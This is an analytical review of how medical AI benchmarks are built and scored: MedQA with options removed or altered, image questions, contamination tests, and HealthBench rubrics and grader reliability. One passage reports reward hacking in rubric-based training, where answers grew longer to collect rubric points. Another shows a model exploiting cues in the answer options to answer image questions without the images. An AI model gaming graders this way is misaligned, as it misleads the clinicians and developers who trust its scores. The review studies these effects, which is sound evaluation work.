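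Twelve questions matter on MedQA because the two leading models missed only 68 each. To score 100%, a model has to match the answer key on all twelve. Wherever the key is wrong, a match suggests that the model has seen the key or was lucky.

### Taking the options away

A model gets the same score whether it knows the answer, recognises it among the options, rules out the others or guesses correctly. To find out how much the options help, Nananukul and Kejriwal removed them from 2,576 questions in MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets and had the twelve models answer in their own words. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to decide whether each answer matched the key. They left out PubMedQA, where the options are "yes", "no" and "maybe" and hiding them would change nothing.

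Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest drop, from 89.8% to 65.9%, and the medical model MedGemma 4B had the largest, from 78.8% to 38.8%.

Blind guessing explains only a small part of this drop. If a model answers a share *k* of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 82.3% means that *k* is 76.4%, so removing lucky guesses should lower the score by about 6 points. Something else must explain the other 25 points, and the ability to recognise or eliminate options is only one possibility.

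Some questions can't be answered fairly without their options. For the man with ST elevation, the answer key gives immediate coronary angiography as the best next step. A model without the options might reply that he needs aspirin at once and a call to the cardiology team, which is sensible but doesn't match the key. Questions that ask which of several statements is true make no sense without the statements. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question, suitable or not, and the mean drop was larger on MedMCQA (36 points) than on MedQA (29 points).

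Lasik and colleagues were more selective, making a question open-ended only if its text made sense on its own. The best of their 21 models, Qwen3.5-122B, still averaged only 63.1% on these questions. Unfair questions therefore can't fully explain low free-text scores, although the exams and models were different.

Marking free text also adds error. Nananukul and Kejriwal asked an outside expert to check 50 of the grader's verdicts, and the expert agreed with 49. But the expert was a veterinarian and saw the grader's verdict and reasons before judging, which makes agreement more likely. In Lasik and colleagues' stricter check, physicians and the grader DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.649. (Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.) The grader accepted 270 of 743 answers and the physicians only 220, so grading error inflated the free-text scores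 in that study. The grader tended to look for overlap with the reference answer and miss mistakes elsewhere in the reply.

The models may also have scored lower without the options because they reasoned less. Nananukul and Kejriwal describe the two conditions as identical apart from the options, but they also recorded how many tokens (words or pieces of words) each model read and wrote. Qwen 3.5 9B used about 5,700 tokens per question with the options and about 530 without. Longer instructions may account for some of that difference, but hardly all of it. The two MedGemma models, which lost the most points, used only about 180 and 210 tokens per question without the options, including the question itself, which leaves little room for written reasoning. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical models rely more on the options than general ones do, but these two may instead have answered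 with too little reasoning.

So 50.9% probably underestimates what the models know. But because a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain doesn't supply four options, even a rough free-text score is more relevant to that use than a precise multiple-choice one.

### Changing the options

Lasik and colleagues kept the options but changed what they contained. They started from 38,431 questions, in Polish and English, from exams for Polish doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Some of these questions list several statements and offer combinations such as "1, 3 and 4" as answers. They deleted the combinations, so that the model had to name every true statement. Where an option said that two others were both correct, they deleted it and asked for all the correct answers. In another group of questions, they replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct".

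Qwen3.5-122B, the best model in the study, scored 28.4 percentage points lower in English and 31 points lower in Polish on these altered questions than on the originals. Its overall accuracy fell from about 77% to 47%.

Part of the drop occurs because the altered format requires a model to judge every statement correctly. Suppose a question has five statements and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In the original format, which listed combinations of statements as answer options, it could often have found the answer from the two or three statements it was sure of. Because the altered format gives no credit for such partial knowledge, a model can lose many points even if it never relied on a trick.

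In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer to 68 of them. They reasoned that a model that works through the medical problem should do about as well as before, because the problem hasn't changed.

| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
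|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

(The article's text assigns three of the drops to different models. The figures here follow its table, where the arithmetic works.)

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. Each estimate is rough because it rests on 68 questions, and the interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from about 3 to 19 points. Still, the difference between the reasoning models and the others is large enough to take seriously.

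Replacing the correct answer with "none" changes the question, and the altered version may not be a fair test of medical reasoning. Many exam items ask for the best next step, and when that option is removed, the second best may still be reasonable. The clinician rejected 32 of the 100 altered questions because the substitution did not work. To choose "none", a model must also be confident enough to reject three plausible options.

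Another weakness of the design is that "none" was always the right answer, so a model that chose it every time would have scored 100% without reading the questions. Lasik and colleagues found that only MediPhi, a small medical model, scored higher on the altered Polish questions, and they traced the gain to its strong tendency to choose "none". Including questions where "none" was wrong would have separated that tendency from medical knowledge.

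### Questions with missing pictures

Other questions pair a patient's story with a scan or a photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) removed the images from such questions in two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* ones.

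The *JAMA* result is less serious than it sounds, because clinicians who reviewed the questions judged most of them solvable from the text, so a good doctor might not have needed the images either. Gu and colleagues ran a stricter test with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the picture. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of these right from the text alone, far too many to be explained by guessing among five options, which would give about 20%. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which is arguably the better response when the picture is missing.

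The researchers then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. With the images, GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, as expected for an easier task. Without the images, its score fell to exactly 20%. This is evidence against the model having simply memorized the answers, since a model that remembered the right diagnosis would have found it even more easily among irrelevant options. It was more likely using hints from how the original options related to each other.

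Gu and colleagues also shuffled the options. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a difference of ten questions that could be due to chance. With images, it rose slightly. When they replaced 40 images with ones that matched a wrong option, making that option correct, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, although they concede that some of the new images may have been harder to read. The study is good evidence that wrong options can give away the answer to image questions, but weaker evidence about text-only banks such as MedQA. In those, Warner and colleagues found that the order of the options mainly affected smaller models and, among the large ones, Grok 4.

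### Do newer models lose less?

There are signs that newer models hold up better when exam questions are changed. In Bedi and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning models held up better than the rest. When the answer options were removed, GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, kept 73% of its multiple-choice score, while Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, kept 48%. (Comparing the drops in points would partly hide this difference, because a low-scoring model has fewer points to lose.) However, Luna is also a much stronger model, so its age may not be the reason.

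However, newer models did not always lose fewer points. The Qwen model that lost about 30 points on the Polish questions came out in 2026, and GPT-5 lost more than the older o3 when Gu and colleagues swapped the images. None of these four studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't show how much of the problem remains.

It would also help to know how doctors do on the altered questions. Bedi and colleagues had no human participants, and the other three studies give no human scores for the altered versions. Doctors would surely lose points without the answer options. If they lost 25 points, a model's loss of 31 would look fairly ordinary, but if they lost five, it would be strong evidence that the models' knowledge is shallower than doctors' and different in kind.

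### Contamination

The question banks are public and many websites carry copies, so models may have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Because developers rarely publish their training data, outsiders have to look for traces of it in what the models write.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models only the answer options for each question and asked them to write the question itself. A grader decided whether the result tested the same thing as the original. The strongest models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest on about 9%. Models that rebuilt more questions also tended to have higher exam scores, with a correlation of 0.87. Memorised questions would produce this pattern, but so would general ability, because a better model is also better at working out what a set of options has in common.

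The models averaged 81.0% accuracy on the questions they could not rebuild and 88.4% on the ones they could. If the scores came mainly from memorised questions, this gap should have been much larger. For every model, the questions it answered correctly but could not rebuild were the largest group, at between 56% and 71% of the total.

Even the seven-point gap may have little to do with memory, because some questions are easier both to answer and to rebuild. Comparing models on the same question holds difficulty constant, and in that comparison the models that had rebuilt a question were no more likely to answer it correctly. The odds ratio was 1.07, where 1 means no link, and chance could easily explain the difference.

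It's also doubtful that the models rebuilt the questions from memory. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 independently rated 120 of the successful attempts. Both judged that 107 could have been inferred from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and neither found any that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original question. This check is weak because the models had been instructed not to invent details about the patient.

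In a more direct test, the models received the first half of each of 180 questions and had to complete it word for word, once with the dataset's name and once without. The name made no difference to how closely the completions matched the originals, and near-exact completions were rare (10 of 2,160 with the name and 4 of 2,160 without).

Together these results make it very unlikely that the models do well mainly by reciting questions from memory, but they can't show that the models had never seen the questions. A model may have learned the link between a case and its answer without being able to reproduce the case from four drug names. The test also can't detect the effect of training on thousands of other, similar exam questions, which could teach a model how examiners write and which details they include as clues.

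Comparing old exams with new ones is a more direct way to check for contamination, because a model can't have seen an exam that took place after its training. Lasik and colleagues applied a test to Polish exams from 2015, 2020 and 2026 that estimates the share of questions whose exact wording a model has probably seen. If contamination were serious, the estimate should be clearly lower for 2026, and it wasn't. But the test also gave Llama 3.3 70B an estimate of 13.5% to 18% on the 2026 exams, which took place after the model's release. Those detections must be false alarms, and with so many of them the test is little help in showing whether contamination is present or absent.

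The cleanest solution is to use unpublished questions. In *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a secure bank of 2,815 questions from a Chinese national exam for medical undergraduates. More than 40,000 students had already answered the questions, which gave reliable estimates of how difficult each one was. The researchers tested 38 models on the full bank and again with an adaptive test, which chooses each question based on the model's previous answers. The adaptive test needed about 37 questions, or 1.3% of the bank, and its results had a correlation of 0.988 with the full-bank results.

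A short test also exposes fewer questions, which matters because every question sent to a commercial model reaches its developer's servers. The main limitation is that the questions' difficulty is close to the average student's level, so they reveal little about how the best models differ.

MedXpertQA relied on rewording questions, which takes less work than writing new ones. Rewording stops a model from matching exact sentences, but it gives less protection than new questions would because the case and the correct answer stay the same.

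### What a pass means for a doctor

The US medical exam was never meant to show on its own that someone is fit to practise. A doctor may enter practice after passing it with little more than 60%, but few people would want Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that scored 67.5% on MedQA, to see patients.

Multiple-choice exams have a good record with human candidates. Zheng and colleagues defend the format by pointing out that licensing bodies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and China all use it. They also cite research indicating that candidates who work through a well-written patient case reason much as they would with an actual patient. The experiments with altered questions do not contradict this, because they tested models.

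Besides passing exams, doctors treat patients under supervision before they are fully licensed, as students and usually for a year or more after graduation. In Poland, doctors take the specialist exam only after their specialty training. Supervisors watch trainees take a history, examine patients, explain a risk and decide when to call for help. Someone who does these things badly may fail the training, even with good exam results.

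The exam covers what supervisors can't easily observe. A trainee may never meet a patient with a particular rare disease, but a few hundred questions can test whether they would know what to do. The pass mark can be fairly low because the exam is only one of several requirements and a new doctor still has colleagues to ask.

A language model that takes the exam has met none of the other requirements for becoming a doctor. Lasik and colleagues list skills that a written exam leaves out, including taking a history, allowing for a patient's other illnesses, communicating uncertainty and making decisions with incomplete information. A chatbot that talks to the public needs all of these skills, and studies with real people are needed to find out whether exam scores predict how its users fare.

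The exams still have some use. Zheng and colleagues propose their test as a screening tool to use before clinical validation, which seems about right. A model that misses a heart attack when the question supplies the ECG result is unlikely to catch one in a man who says he has indigestion, so a low score is a good reason not to pay for a larger study.

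## Conversations graded against physician-written rubrics

Unlike a multiple-choice answer, a written reply can be partly right. It might give correct advice about calling an ambulance, give wrong advice about taking an antacid and leave out driving, so the grader has to decide how much each part counts. In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, physicians made that decision for each conversation when they wrote its rubric.

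### How HealthBench works

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Some of the conversations were generated by a language model, and others came from people trying to make models fail. OpenAI selected the set for difficulty. The users are personas of laypeople and health professionals, so a worried parent in a HealthBench conversation is usually not someone who needed help at the time.

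Each conversation has one or more messages and ends with one from the user. The model under test writes the next reply. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* that OpenAI sorted the conversations into seven themes and the grading criteria into five axes. The themes are emergency referrals, asking for missing context, global health (fitting advice to local diseases and resources), health data tasks such as summarising notes, matching the language to the user's expertise, responding under uncertainty, and giving the right amount of detail. The axes are accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

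The wife's message about her husband's tight chest would probably fall under emergency referrals. In one of Ravichandran and colleagues' examples, the criterion requiring an early, clear emergency referral counts towards completeness. A low completeness score may therefore mean that a model failed to advise calling an ambulance or that it left out a minor detail about diet, and readers can tell which only by checking the individual criteria.

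OpenAI also publishes two subsets. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations on which the leading models of early 2025 did especially badly. HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses only criteria that OpenAI had validated by agreement among several physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas count just 34 such criteria.

### Scoring a reply

The grader model, originally GPT-4.1, gives no partial credit for a criterion. Its verdicts agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other, as Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, notes. The score for a reply is

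score = (points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points).

Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. Suppose one model answers the wife: "This could be a heart attack, because the tightness spread to his arm when he climbed the stairs. Call an ambulance now." Another answers: "It's probably heartburn. Try an antacid and see how he feels in an hour." The table shows how both replies score on an invented rubric.

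| Criterion | Points | "Heart attack" reply | "Heartburn" reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the couple to call an ambulance now | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains why the symptoms suggest the heart | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Tells him not to drive himself | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks whether he can safely take aspirin | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +3 | 3 | 3 |
| Suggests an antacid and a wait | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| **Total** | 25 possible | 18 | −5 |
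| **Score** | | 0.72 | −0.20 |

The "heart attack" reply loses more than a quarter of the points, although two sentences the couple can act on at once may be just what they need. The "heartburn" reply could lead to the man's death, and it scores below zero because the penalty outweighs the points for plain language.

An omission can also count twice. Ravichandran and colleagues, who sell a medical assistant called DR. INFO, describe how one of its replies scored on a HealthBench Hard conversation. A user asked about a patient with haemophilia who was still bleeding into a joint and whose blood pressure was falling. The reply earned 7 points for recommending fluids. It never told the user to call for emergency help, so it missed the 10 points for that advice and lost another 10 for leaving it out. It also missed 8 points because it gave no dose for the clotting factor. The total was −3 out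 of 25, or −0.12.

A model's overall score is the average over all conversations, usually multiplied by 100, but testers treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues count any reply that scores below zero as zero. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026), an independent comparison of medical models, follows OpenAI's procedure for HealthBench Professional and limits only the final average to the range from 0 to 100. The two invented replies would average 0.36 if the negative score became zero and 0.26 if it counted in full. Setting negative scores to zero hides how dangerous the worst replies are, which seems a serious drawback in a health benchmark.

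### Why longer answers earn more points

Longer replies tend to score higher because most criteria give points for mentioning something, and an extra sentence seldom makes a reply fail a criterion it already meets. The "heart attack" reply would score 1.0 with two more sentences about driving and aspirin. It would still score 1.0 if six paragraphs on cholesterol followed, unless the rubric had a criterion against excessive detail.

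Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, tested this directly on another medical benchmark with physician-written criteria. They asked two models for concise, normal or detailed answers to the same 406 cases. The median length of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters and that of Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,500. Both models' scores rose with length, although their medical knowledge had not changed.

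Training on rubric scores may encourage the same habit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average HealthBench answer grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length was essentially unrelated to meeting criteria that require something to be absent. These are correlations, and some of the added text may have been useful. But each added claim could also be wrong, and a false claim lowers the score only if a criterion covers it.

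OpenAI's length adjustment removes the average benefit of extra text. On HealthBench Professional, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which lowers GPT-6 Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7 at 3,185 characters. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts.

Answers under 2,000 characters gain points, and shorter ones gain more. The invented "heart attack" reply is 120 characters, so at HealthBench's steeper rate of 2.99 its score would rise from 72 to about 83. That seems fair in this case, but a reply that was equally short because it left out a warning would get the same bonus.

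The length adjustment works as intended for OpenAI's own models, which OpenAI used to fit the rates. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a review for clinicians of OpenAI's paper, raising the models' wordiness setting from low to medium added about 1,300 characters and 3.9 raw points, and the adjustment removes 3.8 of those points.

The adjustment can also reverse a ranking. The medical model in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) wrote about 4,100 characters per answer on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about 1,700. KMed-31B had the higher raw score, roughly 42 to 39 when estimated from these lengths. After adjustment, KMed-31B scored 25.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.2. KMed-31B also fell behind Claude Opus 5, which it had led. A buyer who saw only the raw scores could conclude that a fairly small model had overtaken two of the leading ones.

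### GPT-6 Astra's scores and the noise ceiling

OpenAI reported scores on all four versions of the test for GPT-6 Astra and four older models. The scores in the table are adjusted for length except where marked.

| Test | Points per 500 characters | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, raw | Astra, mean length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 51.8 | 60.5 | 57.7 | 55.7 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |
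| HealthBench | 2.99 | 56.5 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 1,760 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 36.6 | 34.2 | 1,697 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.5 | 95.4 | 1,742 |

These are Astra's values after the 22 September correction. The software company Vellum recorded Astra's HealthBench Professional score as 63.4 at launch, so the correction appears to have raised it by 1.3 points.

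The five models' scores span 12.9 points on HealthBench Professional but only 2.5 on HealthBench and 0.5 on Consensus. This fits OpenAI's view that HealthBench is nearing a noise ceiling. OpenAI also argues for HealthBench Professional on the grounds that gains there better predict gains on its internal tests. That claim is hard to assess because OpenAI doesn't name those tests or say how strong the relationship is.

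A ceiling at around 58 out of 100 would mean that most of the remaining points depend on criteria that physicians disagree about or that the grader misjudges, so even an excellent answer would not earn them reliably. The models may instead score similarly because they share the same weaknesses, in which case many of the missing points would reflect real faults. To distinguish between these explanations, physicians would have to review the criteria that the best models miss and judge how many a good answer should have met.

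Independent evidence suggests that HealthBench no longer separates models well. The InclusionMed researchers ran it on eight models, ranging from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to the much smaller Qwen3.8 27B, and left it out of their index because the standard deviation of the scores was at most 4 points. It's surprising that such different models scored so alike. Whatever the cause, this strengthens the case against using HealthBench to rank them.

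HealthBench may still be useful for measuring progress in the models that most people use. On HealthBench Hard, OpenAI reported 20.2 for GPT-5.3 Instant, which ChatGPT's free users had in the spring of 2026, and 31.4 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. A gain that large is hard to attribute to noise.

Consensus is the closest to saturation in the ordinary sense of scores near the maximum, with every model above 95. But its criteria include basics such as referring an emergency early and clearly, so a genuine miss could be serious even at these scores. An average of 95.5 doesn't show whether a model's misses concern emergencies or something milder.

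### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026 with ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of its chatbot for health professionals. Physicians either used the chatbot in their normal work or deliberately looked for its weaknesses (red teaming). Each physician wrote the rubric for their own conversation and rated the chatbot's answer from 1 to 7. A second physician reviewed both, and a third stage resolved any ambiguities. OpenAI kept 525 of the 15,079 candidate conversations.

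The set overrepresents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, and about a third of it comes from red teaming, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. OpenMFM counts 256 consultations about diagnosis or treatment, 142 writing tasks and 78 research questions. A physician might ask what else could explain the 55-year-old's chest pain, or have the chatbot draft his discharge letter.

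Because of this selection, the score is not the share of good answers. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. Before its launch, physicians tried it in 6,924 conversations from their daily work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. Both figures come from OpenAI, and both may well be right, since the score measures how many points the product earns on difficult cases and the percentage measures how often physicians found an ordinary answer acceptable.

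The rubrics are also much shorter than HealthBench's. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, count 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, so the verdict on a single criterion can decide half or more of a conversation's score. Some criteria bundle several requirements. If one gives 6 points for mentioning "at least one of" three warning signs, a reply earns the same 6 points for mentioning one as for mentioning all three.

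Dixit and Hosseini split such bundles into separate criteria, here three worth 2 points each, and had the same grader mark the same replies again. Splitting every bundle, including those that demand "all of" several things, lowered the scores of six models by between 0.6 and 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader. The ranking stayed the same. The absolute level of a score therefore depends partly on how physicians happened to phrase the criteria, while comparisons between models are sturdier. (The physicians may also have meant exactly what they wrote, since one warning sign is sometimes enough.)

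The InclusionMed researchers published newer results in November 2026. They ran each conversation eight times at high reasoning effort, with GPT-5.4 as the grader, and broke down the length-adjusted scores by the main skill each task requires.

| Skill | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Median of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 82.0 | 78.5 | 69.8 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
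| Clinical decision-making | 63.6 | 62.9 | 59.5 | 52.8 | 55.5 |
| Safety and ethics | 62.5 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Medical calculation | 56.3 | 51.8 | 48.4 | 54.0 | 47.0 |

The study's 22 models do not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. All ten of the top models did best on patient communication, but this is limited evidence about public use, because the category has at most 32 conversations and the user in them is a clinician who wants help communicating. Scores varied most on safety and ethics, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 21.0.

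The researchers also sorted the individual criteria by what they assess. Seven of the ten models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, the skill that matters most for the man with "indigestion". The median pass rate in that category was 66%.

### Comparisons with physicians and rival models

OpenAI has compared its models with physicians on both benchmarks. The Decoder reported that on HealthBench, physicians could still improve the replies of models from September 2024 by editing them, but by April 2025 unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI gave each task to a physician in a suitable specialty, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0.

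| Task | ChatGPT for Clinicians | GPT-5.4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 51.0 | about 51 | 42.7 |
| Writing and documentation | 64.1 | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Medical research | 67.0 | 58.1 | 56.3 |

Writing tasks make up 27% of the test but account for more than half of the gap between the physicians and ChatGPT for Clinicians. Plain GPT-5.4 scored barely higher than the physicians on these tasks, so ChatGPT for Clinicians must add something that earns points and that the physicians and plain GPT-5.4 tend to leave out.

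In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a rival system they built for their company, TietAI, which checks writing tasks for drugs that would be dangerous for the patient. In one example, the user asks for a translation of instructions that include loperamide, a diarrhoea medicine, for a patient who should not take it because of a fever. The system refuses or adds a warning, whereas a physician might simply translate the text. If many of the writing tasks contain hidden dangers like this, the physicians' 32.1 reflects how they understood the assignment more than their medical knowledge, though a patient would still be better off with the warning.

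The selection of hard cases complicates the comparison further, because the physicians rated difficulty by how well OpenAI's own models answered. Suppose an OpenAI model and a rival each answer 80 of 100 conversations well, and the test then includes the OpenAI model's failures at 3.5 times their normal rate. Its 20 failures count as 70, next to 80 successes, so it succeeds on only 53% of the test. If the rival's failures are unrelated, it still succeeds on 80%, although the two models are equally good. If both fail on the same conversations, both score 53%.

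The selection of hard cases should therefore put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage or affect all models equally. GPT-5.4 still scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 (47.0) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (43.8), so the selection is unlikely to explain its lead.

Physicians would also benefit from the selection if they found different conversations hard. But they seem to find many of the same ones hard, because they scored 55.7 on typical conversations from normal work, well above their overall 43.7. ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 69.0 on those typical conversations and was statistically tied with physicians on difficult conversations from normal work. The evidence that it outperforms physicians is therefore stronger for ordinary questions than for hard ones.

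Other features of the design may favour OpenAI. The people who wrote the rubrics had just worked with its chatbot, whose style may have influenced their idea of a good answer. OpenAI also says that feedback from its network of more than 260 physicians informs how ChatGPT responds, a description that closely matches the group behind HealthBench. Models that learn from one group of physicians' preferences could well do better on rubrics by the same group, even if other physicians would prefer a different answer. Nobody can tell from the published scores how large this effect is.

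A comparison OpenAI published in June 2026 avoids some of these problems. Physicians replied to health conversations chosen to be representative rather than difficult, and a separate panel of physicians judged their replies alongside those from several models. The panel reviewed 3,500 replies. It rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians for accuracy, completeness and communication, among other qualities, and found that it less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context. The comparison is probably better evidence about everyday questions than either benchmark, although OpenAI ran it and doesn't say whether the panel knew which replies came from a model.

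### Only the next reply counts

Both benchmarks supply the conversation up to the last reply, which the model under test writes. Even when a conversation has several turns, the model did not write the earlier answers and cannot change what the user said in response. Cruz and Rey-Blanco found a follow-up message from the user in only 115 of the 525 conversations in HealthBench Professional (22%).

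When a conversation has earlier turns, the benchmarks test whether a model can use what the person has already said. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco gave their system the whole conversation instead of only the last message, its score rose from 61.0 to 66.0 with one grader and from 52.2 to 58.5 with another. A request for "a table of permitted foods", for example, makes little sense without the earlier question about the diet.

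Rubrics that grade a single reply can't test whether a model can find out what the user has left out. If a man writes "bad indigestion since last night what can i take", a good rubric would give points for asking where the pain is and whether it spreads, but the test ends there. In a real conversation he might answer "just burning, no pain", because he doesn't think of the tightness in his chest as pain. The model would then have to detect that information is still missing and ask in a different way. A model that would instead accept his answer and recommend an antacid gets the same score as one that would ask again.

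A fixed conversation also hides the effect of a model's own earlier mistakes. If the model had agreed at the start that the problem sounded like indigestion, the man might have stopped mentioning other symptoms, and the model might have stuck to its first opinion. OpenAI uses simulated users in its mental-health tests partly because some problems emerge only over a long exchange. The InclusionMed researchers found few multi-round tests for physical complaints. Only 79 of the 388 medical benchmarks they collected involve several rounds of interaction, and none of the five in their final index is meant mainly for patients and the public.

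## How reliable rubric grading is

Every verdict on the invented rubric for the man with chest pain was obvious, because the reply either told the couple to call an ambulance or didn't. Many real verdicts are harder. For example, physicians can reasonably disagree about whether a reply that says "see a doctor today, and go to hospital if the pain gets worse" meets a criterion that asks for a clear emergency referral. In HealthBench, a grader model has to decide such cases.

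### Disagreement among physicians

To check its grader, OpenAI collected and published 60,896 verdicts from physicians, each on whether a HealthBench reply met one criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed all of them. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. Exactly two physicians judged almost every case, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but two people answering "met" at random 77% of the time, as often as the physicians did, would agree on about 65%. Corrected for chance, the physicians' agreement is a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.36.

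Little of the disagreement comes from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case.

The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences in quality, since some replies meet a criterion and others fail it. With two physicians per case, the variance due to disagreement is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 60% of the total variance, which leaves a little over 20 of the 82 points for real differences between replies.

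Missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or had ambiguous phrasing, on 13.4% when only the medical evidence was uncertain, and on 13.2% when nothing was. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high with missing information as with no uncertainty. Perhaps physicians easily agree that a reply should admit the evidence is unclear, but imagine different patients when the user leaves out facts. However, the type of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

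Benchmark makers could reduce disagreement by filling in the missing facts, but this would make the conversations less realistic. The man who types "bad indigestion since last night" leaves out nearly everything a physician would want to know. The two HealthBench themes that matter most for him, asking for missing context and emergency referrals, also had the highest disagreement, at 30.0% and 25.8%.

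Disagreement on this scale can produce a noise ceiling. Random errors in single verdicts largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations, so they add little variation to a model's average score, but they still limit how high it can go. If an excellent reply would satisfy only 80% of physicians on each criterion, it would score about 80 points out of 100. Two excellent models would both score about 80, even if one gave better advice.

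The physicians' verdicts don't, however, show how high HealthBench's ceiling is, because they cover only the 34 consensus criteria, on which OpenAI's recent models already score above 95. Most of the points these models miss must come from criteria that a physician wrote for a single conversation, which make up about 86% of the total. A Japanese adaptation of HealthBench provides a little evidence on the full mix of criteria. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), pairs of physicians judged replies against 911 criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.51. That is better than 0.36 but still leaves a lot of disagreement. OpenAI's view that scores near 58 are approaching the ceiling is plausible, but nobody has shown it.

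### Agreement between graders and physicians

OpenAI's original grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that matched the physicians' with the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader found. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

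If a physician marks 77 of 100 cases "met" and 23 "not met", a grader that always answers "met" is right 77 times, but its macro F1 is only 0.44 because it never finds a failure. A grader that misses ten of the 23 failures and wrongly marks ten of the other 77 cases "not met" is right 80 times and has a macro F1 of 0.72, close to GPT-4.1's.

Physicians' macro F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. More recently, *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's open model Gemma-4-31B on the same cases. The model scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for the physicians.

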